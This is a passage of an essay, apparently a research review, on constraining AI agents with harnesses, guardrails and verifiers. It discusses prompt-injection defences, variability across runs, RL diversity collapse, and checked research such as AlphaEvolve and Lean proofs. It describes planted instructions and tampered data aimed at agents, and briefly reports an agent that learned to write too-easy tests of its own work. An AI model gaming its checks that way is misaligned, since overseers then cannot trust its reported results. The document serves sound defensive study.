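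With GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without the check and 29.0% with it. When Girrens and Wang split the tasks into conversations of two to five requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. The two versions of the agent differed only in the check, which makes these comparisons unusually clean. The check stopped about 53% of all single-request runs, counting runs with planted attacks.

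Some of this loss probably comes from the design. Girrens and Wang list the planning model's inputs as the format for plans, the available tools, and descriptions of earlier results. The list doesn't include the security rules, so the model could easily write a plan that the harness would reject. Prudentia has access to the rules and can change its approach during a run. But the Prudentia study also used more capable models, so the two studies can't show how much each difference matters.

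Girrens and Wang don't allow a second attempt because they don't want an unsafe plan to be repeatedly adjusted until it is approved. But the check happens before any tool runs, so on the first request in a session, no stored text from an attacker could influence a revision, although a malicious tool description still could. Allowing one revision might recover much of the lost task success, and it would be easy to test.

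### Tasks that depend on untrusted data

Other losses would remain even with a perfect planner, because some rules conflict with the task itself. Girrens and Wang consider, for example, a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice. The account number is on the invoice, and an attacker may have changed it. The harness can't distinguish a genuine number from a planted one, so a rule against payments based on untrusted data blocks both.

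*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports large drops in task success from such conflicts. CaMeL, another system with information-flow rules, completed 18 of 48 banking runs with its rules switched on. TypeGuard, a similar system, fell from 15 of 21 Slack tasks to 8. Its developers said many of the tasks need data flows "that no secure policy would admit" and suggested asking the user to confirm them. Randori, which allows endorsement, completed about twice as many banking runs as CaMeL. It failed many of those tasks when endorsement was removed, but allowing endorsement made it somewhat less secure.

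Losses can disappear when the task doesn't depend on untrusted data. Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of 84 tests in which a browser agent has to post a comment or vote for a post on a simulated website. The harness hid everything other users had written, and the agent needed none of it to find the right button. Prudentia never needed approval, and with all four models it completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. With o3-mini on a copy of Reddit, completion rose from 25.0% to 58.3%. Every test contained a planted instruction that often distracted the basic agent but was hidden from Prudentia, so this result shows how the rules help during an attack, and they wouldn't raise success on a website without planted text.

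The Lisbon trip falls between these cases. Searching for flights and comparing prices requires little from strangers except numbers, which a harness can pass to the agent without showing it the page. But choosing a quiet hotel from guests' reviews depends on text that anyone could have written. A user could ask for both in one sentence, and the rules would interfere only with choosing the hotel.

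### What happens after a refusal

A refusal may end the task, or the agent may try another way to complete it. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a harness that suggests remedies whenever it refuses a call, such as completing an earlier step first, getting approval for that one call, or running the data through a trusted program that removes private details. Without these suggestions, an agent may keep searching for more information. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that this can't unblock a call refused because of its labels, since reading more data can only make the labels stricter.

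Their harness can also create a temporary copy of the agent, which they call a branch, to read untrusted text. The branch may return only an answer in a preset form, such as a whole number or a choice from a short list. For example, a branch of the Lisbon agent could read a hotel's website and return "lift" or "no lift", and the harness would then discard everything else the branch had read. A malicious website could still make the branch return the wrong answer, but it couldn't send the main agent a new instruction. The designers must decide whether to treat the branch's answer as trusted.

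Across 20 long office tasks and three models, the harness completed 87% to 91% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Similar agents with the rules switched off completed 90.0% to 92.5%, so the rules lowered completion very little. For one of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna, completion dropped from 88% to 35.0% without the suggested remedies, and to 56.5% when branches were removed instead. The rules blocked attacks equally well in all three versions, which differed only in how the agent could continue.

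This is strong evidence that the same rule can reduce task success a little or a lot, depending on what surrounds it. However, Kravchenko and colleagues themselves designed the 20 tasks to test recovery from refusals, so the remedies may matter less in ordinary work. On a different set of tasks, where an attacker had often tampered with the agent's memory, their agent completed only 64% to 77% of the tasks.

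A guardrail can also replace a bad action with a better one. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, borrowed this approach from control theory, the engineering of systems such as autopilots. They measure how far the system is from failure. For a shopping agent, this margin is the budget minus the total in the basket. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. The safety value of a situation is

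V = max over policies of (min over time of the margin).

V is the smallest safety margin the system will have if the agent acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. Like a shield, the guardrail intervenes before that happens. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, by trial and error in a simulator, to estimate V from text rather than calculate it from a complete model of the environment. The same model also generates a replacement for any action it classifies as unsafe.

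One of their shopping tests shows why a harness needs to act early. A basket held seven items costing 469.89 dollars, the budget was 50 dollars, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An unguarded model, Llama 3.1 8B, first removed items costing 68.50 and 23.95 dollars, and the budget was still within reach. Then it removed one costing 14.47 dollars. The two cheapest items left cost 16.99 and 34.00 dollars, or 50.99 together, so no choice of the last two removals could meet the budget. The model ended with a basket worth 118.98 dollars. A harness that checked only the final payment would have refused it, and the customer would have bought nothing.

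With the guardrail, the basket ended up within budget from seven of eight starting points, compared with four or five for small models without it. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, so the guardrail may not add much to a capable shopping agent. The test used only eight baskets and counted any basket within budget as a success, even if it lacked what the customer most wanted.

In the driving test, a language model steered a simulated car past obstacles using only written descriptions of the car's surroundings. The guardrail's own steering brought the car safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for a version that received exact positions and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

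Pandya and colleagues then had the guardrail monitor three small driving models and take control only when it predicted a failure. This raised the success rate of all three. A guardrail that could only stop the car did not, because a stopped car never reaches its goal. The stopping guardrail had the fewest failures, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, whereas a real car would still be on the road.

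These learned guardrails make failures rarer but don't enforce invariants. With the guardrail steering, 18.8% of the driving runs still failed, partly because the guardrail overestimated the chance of recovery. For the shopping agent, a harness could keep the hard limit at checkout to guarantee that the customer never overspends, and use the learned guardrail before that point to make it more likely that the agent can still buy something within the limit.

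## Is variation between runs a source of ability or a sign of error?

A harness can stop the Lisbon agent from spending more than 700 dollars in any run, but the agent may still find a good trip on Monday and fail on Tuesday with the same request. Much of this variation is chance, because a language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. Making agents more repeatable would make them less useful if chance helps them find solutions they would otherwise miss, but more useful if it mostly causes mistakes.

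### One success or eight

Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. Then

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success in all k tries = pᵏ.

Pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If each try independently has an 80% chance of success, then for eight tries pass@k is about 99.9997% (1 − 0.2⁸) and pass^k is about 17% (0.8⁸).

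A programmer who runs this agent eight times on the same bug will almost certainly get a repair that passes good tests, and can keep that one. But an airline that uses the same agent to process eight customers' refunds has an 83% chance of getting at least one wrong.

An average success rate doesn't show how much an agent varies between runs. Two agents can both average 80% even if one's results vary from run to run and the other always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each task is run eight times, the repeatable agent succeeds at least once on 80% of tasks, and it succeeds all eight times on those same tasks. The varied agent is better if something can check the results. Without a check, the repeatable agent is easier to use because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

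If the tries produce short answers, voting can sometimes replace a check. When five independent tries are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But if each is right 30% of the time and the wrong answers all agree, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Neither method works for actions that nobody can undo. The Lisbon agent can draft eight itineraries and keep the best, but it can't do the same with ticket purchases.

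### Straying from the usual tools

When an agent succeeds at a task on one run and fails on the next, it may have made a mistake in the failed run, or it may have taken an equally good approach and been unlucky. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) studied this using records from Toolathlon, a set of 108 realistic tasks that average about 20 rounds of tool calls. Twenty-two models had attempted each task three times. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 65.0% failed every time, 12.5% succeeded every time, and 22.5% had mixed results.

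For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by the same family of models as the one under study. If T is the set of tools in a run and C is this list, the run's adherence to the usual path is

|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

Suppose successful Lisbon runs usually use a flight search, a hotel search and a booking form. A run that uses the two searches and a web browser has an adherence of 0.5, because the list and the run include four different tools between them and share two.

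Successful runs by different models tended to use similar tools. On 58% of the tasks Lee could analyse, the average similarity between their sets of tools was above 0.6. Among the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, successful runs also had higher adherence than failed runs by the same model on the same task, by an average of 0.060 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). Lee estimates that this difference corresponds to a success rate 5.3 percentage points higher. The effect is modest, and successful runs in these pairs had an average adherence of only 0.644, so agents often succeed without keeping closely to the usual tools.

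Lee found no reliable difference in the first half of a run and a clear one only towards the end. After a call to an unusual tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too.

Lee reads this as evidence that straying causes failure. Comparing runs by the same model on the same task rules out differences in model ability and task difficulty as explanations. The causal reading also assumes that the chance differences between runs are unrelated to anything else that affects success. In support of this assumption, Lee found that an agent's first tool call didn't predict how the run would end.

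But an agent that is already failing may turn to unusual tools because the usual ones haven't worked, which would also explain why the gap opens late. In one of Lee's examples, the usual tools included one for writing a file. A failed run matched a successful one for five steps, then made a long series of unusual calls and ended without writing the file. Not using that tool lowered the run's adherence, but the run also failed because it didn't write the file.

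Lee accepts that some unmeasured factor could cause both straying and failure. To test this, Lee proposes copying runs at the three-quarter mark and steering one copy back towards the usual tools. Nobody has yet done this, so Lee's estimate that restarting the third of runs that have strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7% is only a projection. The experiments on fixed procedures suggest that forcing an agent onto one path can do more harm than a gentle correction.

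Some variation seems harmless. In Yagubyan's tests, variation in the details passed to the tools had no reliable connection with success. But agents gave correct results 90.2% of the time where their runs used similar tools in a similar order, and 61.2% where they didn't. This comparison is weaker evidence about causes than Lee's, because easy tasks may produce both similar runs and correct results.

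### How training reduces variety

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model tries each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful tries more likely. Correct solutions that were already common tend to get the most reinforcement, so the model's output becomes less varied.

Researchers measure this variety by entropy. If the model gives each possible next token a probability pᵢ, the entropy is

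H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), Cui and colleagues found that performance R during training roughly follows

R = −a eᴴ + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. With a positive, performance rises as entropy falls, up to a limit of b − a when no variety is left. In effect, the model gives up variety for success.

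Randomness is useful during training because a model can learn only from solutions it happens to try. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, after which it stopped exploring. For a choice between two tokens, that drop is like going from 95% confidence in one of them to almost 99%. But too much randomness obscures the learning signal with noise and makes training unstable, according to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025).

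Lower entropy doesn't make a model more predictable in every way. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models whose entropy fell more were also worse calibrated. Such a model would vary less between runs, but its confidence would be a poorer guide to whether it was right.

### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem.

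Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers on one set of problems. For 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved, at least one try had sound reasoning. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding some solutions it could already find, but leaves it unable to find others.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) offers an explanation. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its tries, and training uses eight tries at a time. All eight will fail 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so training rarely has a success to reinforce. Training on easier problems also makes the model less varied in general, so the rare solution may disappear before training reinforces it.

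Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that the narrowing happens but attribute it to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it would almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-try score, but it can still reduce variety. Their method trains mostly on problems where all or nearly all tries failed. The table gives the percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved.

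| Training | MATH-500, one try | MATH-500, 256 tries | AIME 2025, one try | AIME 2025, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard method (GRPO) | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
| Focused on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the drop from 53.3% to 46.7% is a difference of two problems. The new method kept most of the single-try gain without lowering the 256-try score, though standard training still did slightly better on a single try. Stopping training earlier also helped. On two other tests, continuing from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the average single-try score from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-try score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

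Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although a larger number eventually became unsolvable. They take this as evidence that training can teach new abilities. But a model that fails 256 times might still succeed on 1% of tries, so the original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems.

Other results support the sceptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all of them within 64 tries. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) chose more carefully among an untrained model's outputs and nearly matched the benefit of training when the model gives only one answer. Against the sceptics, *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used problems built to require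 new strategies, and training in stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family of them.

These experiments mostly concern single answers, but an agent can also use what it finds at one step to choose the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave a search agent 64 tries at questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. The agent solved 77 of 100 before reinforcement learning and 81 after it, gaining five questions and losing one. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. A more convincing result comes from comparing it with an agent trained to copy expert solutions to the same training problems. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the copying agent couldn't, and failed on only one that the copying agent solved.

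None of the models in the studies by Yue, Zhou, Chen and Zhai had more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial agents. But it seems possible to improve success on one try without reducing success over many. Zhou's method keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight early tries all failed, and it improved both scores compared with standard training.

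### Are more capable models more repeatable?

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how consistently an agent succeeded or failed. If p is its success rate on a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. Scores were modest for all the models, including the newest. Overall reliability, which also covers calibration and robustness to changes such as rephrased instructions, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. The gains were moderate in simulated customer service, which has a fixed set of tools, and barely visible on general assistant tasks that involved the open web. This somewhat supports the idea that open-ended work is harder to make predictable, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

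The consistency score can fall as an agent improves. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, but if its success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50%, its score falls from 0.81 to zero. This may partly explain why smaller models often looked as consistent as larger ones.

Lee avoids this problem by counting only tasks that a model solved at least once in three runs. All figures in the table are percentages.

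| Model | At least one of three | One try | All three | Solved tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.4 | 43.5 | 30.6 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 54.6 | 35.2 | 16.7 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.5 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 48.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 33.0 | 18.9 | 5.7 | 82.9 |
| o3 | 26.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

By this measure, more capable models are usually more repeatable, but models of similar ability can still differ a great deal in repeatability. Grok 4 Fast and o3 perform almost equally well on a single try, but Grok 4 Fast is the better choice if someone can check three results and keep the best, and o3 is better if every run needs to succeed.

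The table also shows that extra tries help less than the simple formula suggests. If Claude Opus 4.5 had a 43.5% chance on every task, it would solve 82% of them at least once in three tries. It actually solved 57.4%, because it nearly always fails some tasks and nearly always solves others.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into a consistent part and a varying part:

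error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the correct total for the Lisbon trip is 600 dollars, and the agent answers 590 half the time and 630 the other half. Its average answer is 610, so the squared bias is 10² = 100. Each answer is 20 dollars from that average, so the variance is 20² = 400. The total error is 500, of which 80% is variance. Hägele and colleagues call this share error-incoherence.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 samples each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers split the answers to each science question into a longer and a shorter half, variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about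 equally accurate.

As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even as a model becomes more accurate and more repeatable. If a model's squared bias falls from 40 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 10, that share rises from 33% to 67%. On the hardest questions, variance fell more slowly than bias, so the remaining mistakes were harder to foresee.

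Averaging answers reduces this kind of error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of E answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E. They note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, because an agent usually can't go back to where it started.

More recent results suggest that better models can be much more repeatable. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the causes of faults in software systems, with three runs per case. Most of the improvement from the model Luna to the stronger Sol came from solving every time what Luna had solved only sometimes. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so the share solved every time rose by at least 26 points.

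On harder tasks, even the best models still give inconsistent results. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested agents on rebuilding electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins, with each of 18 tasks run twice. GPT-6 Astra passed both trials on 27.8% of the tasks without guidance about what the circuit did, and on 38.9% with it. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 33.3% with or without guidance, but guidance cut the average gap between its two scores from 16.0 points to 7.1. Two weaker models had small gaps only because they scored near zero both times.

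### Variety without unpredictability

Trying several approaches helps an agent when it doesn't know which one will work, but the choice of approaches doesn't have to be unpredictable. Computers usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If a developer fixes eight seeds, along with everything else that could alter a run, the agent will make the same eight attempts every time, so it keeps the benefit of variety without varying between runs. A fixed list of eight strategies would have a similar effect.

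Like the varied responses of Ashby's regulator, varied attempts can also make the result easier to predict, as long as a reliable check picks out a successful one. Searches that keep only results that pass a check rely on this.

When every run counts, as in paying for a hotel, the evidence goes against the middle version of the inseparability claim, that each gain in predictability makes an agent somewhat less useful. Once an agent succeeds at a task more than half the time, any further improvement also makes its results more repeatable. The claim has more support when someone can check many attempts and training has removed the rare successful ones. Even then, the better training methods recovered most or all of the loss, so the loss seems to come from removing the wrong variation rather than from repeatability itself.

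## Can research and invention be done under fixed checks?

Research is the hardest case for bounded novelty, because it is difficult to write rules about a result that nobody can describe. A mathematician who asks for a proof may not know whether one exists, whereas someone who asks the Lisbon agent for a weekend away knows roughly what the answer will look like. But people can often test a result they couldn't have described. A mathematician may have no idea how to prove a conjecture and still be able to check every line of a proof.

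Many research systems therefore let a language model propose anything at all, and use a verifier, a procedure that checks finished results, to decide what to keep. Suppose a share p of the proposals are valid, and the verifier accepts a valid proposal with probability t and an invalid one with probability f. Then the share of accepted results that are valid is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If the verifier never accepts an invalid result, every accepted result is valid, however bad the proposals are. Otherwise, the verifier's mistakes matter more on harder problems, where fewer proposals are valid. If one proposal in a million is valid and the verifier accepts one invalid proposal in a thousand, only about one accepted result in a thousand will be valid.

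### Evolving programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that searches for better computer programs. It works like this:

1. The user writes a function that scores any solution, and a starting program with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program can be very crude.
2. The harness picks an earlier program from a database and puts it in a prompt, along with some other programs and their scores.
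3. A language model proposes specific changes to the code.
4. The harness makes the changes, runs the new program and scores it. The tests get harder as they go on, so weak programs drop out early.
5. Promising programs go into the database, which keeps a varied collection as well as the best scorers, and the loop starts again.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this search to natural selection: the model supplies the variation, and the user's scoring function measures fitness. Selection matters as well as the number of tries. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, the search did worse on both problems they tested.

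The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen published a method in 1969 that takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one of the same general kind. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It also improved on the best known methods for 13 other sizes of matrix.

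Checking such a method is much easier than finding it. A method with 48 multiplications consists of 48 triples of number lists, u, v and w, with 16 numbers in each list. It is correct if

Σ uᵣ(i) vᵣ(j) wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for every i, j and k from 1 to 16, where the sum runs over the 48 triples and T is a fixed table that defines matrix multiplication. That makes 16³ = 4,096 equations, which a computer can check almost instantly. Nobody had to foresee how AlphaEvolve would get there. Its changes to the search program included code that replaced some values at random to encourage exploration, which the model labelled a "hallucination loss".

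Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way to arrange 593 spheres so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own business. One speeds up a calculation used to train its Gemini models by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Another helps decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

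−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, though other goals also play a part. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave memory that few other jobs could use. This formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources that would otherwise sit idle.

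The search that produced the formula was unpredictable, but the formula always gives the same score for the same numbers. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found suitable, so even a bad formula couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. Novikov and colleagues say they chose AlphaEvolve over reinforcement learning partly because the code it writes is more predictable and easier to debug. An open-ended agent can therefore invent a much simpler program that does the daily work.

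Other developers can build systems like AlphaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two inputs give the same output.

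The mathematician Terence Tao sets out the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). It turns (x, y, z) into three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Routine algebra shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, at the second point xy is −3/2, so the first number in the output is (−1/2)³ × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

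A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. For a typical map of this degree, making the determinant constant means satisfying about 1,300 equations, while each of the map's three parts has only 120 coefficients to adjust. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) independently checked the result with the proof checker Isabelle. The entry has the same date as the announcement.

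Mathematicians could be certain that the conjecture was false before they had a good explanation of why. Tao has since shown that the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product usually has three linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. But he still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one step of the construction.

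### Proofs too long to check by eye

Most proofs are much harder to check than this counterexample. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Lean is a widely used language for writing such proofs.

In October 2026, an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The 1991 conjecture is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only for a short time. The model had a proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The main idea was a newly constructed differential equation. OpenAI also announced a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain computations must take. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, and it was an assumption in hundreds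 of papers.

Even the success rate of such work is hard to forecast. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results that OpenAI had published earlier that month. The model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems and had results on about 9% of them, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. Someone who knew both figures couldn't have predicted which problems the model would solve, or whether it would prove or refute a given conjecture. Of the 372 results, 78 were counterexamples.

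The guarantee is narrower but much firmer. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, however the model found the proof. Lean restricts which arguments count as proofs but not which ideas they use, so the results can still be as surprising as Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness requires. This is a good counterexample to the strong version of the inseparability claim, because the work is useful and unscripted, and an invariant still holds for every accepted result.

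A reader who accepted only formally certified proofs would have had to set aside many of the October results that are probably correct. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, leaving 58% without one, while Quanta Magazine puts the certified share at about a third. But uncertified proofs are riskier. Within days, OpenAI had listed three proofs as withdrawn and 14 others as needing repair, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

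Writing formal proofs is getting faster as models improve. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November they could do it in 30 hours. The model behind OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* wrote Lean certificates for all ten of the paper's results. Finding the solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens in total.

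### When the checker is another model

Some fields have no checker as strict as Lean. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) had language models design formulas that predict how rubber, brain tissue and pig skin resist being stretched or squeezed. A valid formula must obey nine physical constraints. For example, stretching a material and letting it return to its original shape must not create energy, and rotating the whole sample must not change its stored energy.

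One agent, the Creator, wrote a model of the material as a program. In some runs a second agent, the Inspector, read the program and sent it back if it seemed to break any of the nine constraints. The researchers then ran numerical tests on the finished models. The table gives the percentage of accepted models that passed all the tests.

| Language model | Creator alone | With Inspector | With Inspector and optional tests |
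|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90 | 95 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | 60 | 83 |

Even with Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, about one unchecked proposal in ten was physically invalid, and the Inspector still let some invalid proposals through. I doubt that the Inspector made much difference for Opus. The share of valid proposals rose from 90% to 95%, a gain of about six out of 120, which could be chance. Of the Opus proposals that the Inspector rejected and the researchers then tested, 97% were valid, so the Inspector can't have caught many real violations. With Kimi, most of the rejections were correct.

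In the last column, the Inspector could run the numerical tests itself but was told to do so only when unsure. Opus usually ran one or two, and sometimes skipped a test that would have revealed a violation. A harness that ran every test on every model would have rejected all the violations that the researchers found. Tacke and colleagues chose not to do this because they wanted to measure what the language models understood. If the goal is only to get valid models, compulsory tests are clearly better than optional ones.

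Even compulsory tests could not prove that a model satisfies the constraints, because they would cover many deformations and rotations but not all of them. A failed test would still prove a violation. Tacke and colleagues argue that the tests are unlikely to miss a faulty model, since it would usually break the constraints over a wide range of deformations.

The agents still produced good models under the checks. The best valid model that Opus produced in ten runs fitted the pig skin data better than a model designed by experts.

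### Rewriting Bun

Engineers can use an existing program's tests as the verifier for a new version. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite them, according to a passage the blogger skybrian quotes. The agents did the initial port in 11 days. Sumner asked for a mechanical translation that changed Bun's behaviour as little as possible. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both versions. This let a harness automate much of the work, as Willison (2026) points out. Sumner didn't expect the experiment to succeed, but decided to adopt the new version after a high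 share of the tests began to pass.

The Rust compiler provided a different kind of check. A test covers only the inputs it tries, but the compiler rejects any program in "safe" Rust that could make certain memory errors, even on inputs no one has tried. The compiler enforces an invariant, but a narrow one, because a program with no memory errors can still give wrong answers.

Neither check replaced human supervision. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' outputs for problems and having Claude change the loop to fix them. After adopting the new version, the team went through 11 rounds of automated security review and dealt with the findings. The tests hadn't removed these flaws, though some may have been in the old version too.

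The port was also less open-ended than a search for a proof, because the old program already showed what the new code should do. Nobody could have predicted that code line by line. A team inventing a new product has no such set of tests to start from.

### What a verifier misses

A verifier checks only the formal statement it is given, which may not match the original problem. Suppose a model has to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement mistakenly says "two odd numbers". The proof is then trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept it, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after OpenAI published its 372 results, and at that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a statement is far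 less work than reading a proof, but it still takes someone who understands the problem.

A search can also find options that score well but are bad in ways the score doesn't measure, and this becomes more likely as it tries more options. For example, the more itineraries the Lisbon agent compares on price, the more likely it is to find one that is cheap for a reason the parents would hate. Quantilizers are meant to reduce this problem.

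Novikov and colleagues took precautions against weak checks. AlphaEvolve's matrix search uses approximate numbers, so an almost correct method might have passed a test that allowed for rounding errors. The evaluator therefore rounded each number to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method. AlphaEvolve also made part of the software that runs a language model 32% faster. Each version had to give the right results on random inputs, but a program that did so could still fail on rare inputs. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

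It also matters who writes the test. In the programming task Farquhar and colleagues used, an agent with ordinary training learned to write tests that were too easy. A model can safely write its own Lean proof because Lean checks the proof independently. But if the model also writes the formal statement, someone else needs to read that statement.

Writing a good check can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. They often learned what they wanted only by seeing its output. In such work, the check is fixed during each search, but people revise it between searches.

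### Work without a verifier

Many valuable tasks have no reliable automatic test. AlphaEvolve can't work on problems that need manual experiments. It can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to define, such as a program's simplicity, but that grader can be wrong, like the Inspector. OpenAI's October announcement also included a physics result on the mathematical existence of the theory of the strong nuclear force. Experts, including a Nobel laureate, were still reviewing it, whereas Lean had checked the other two results.

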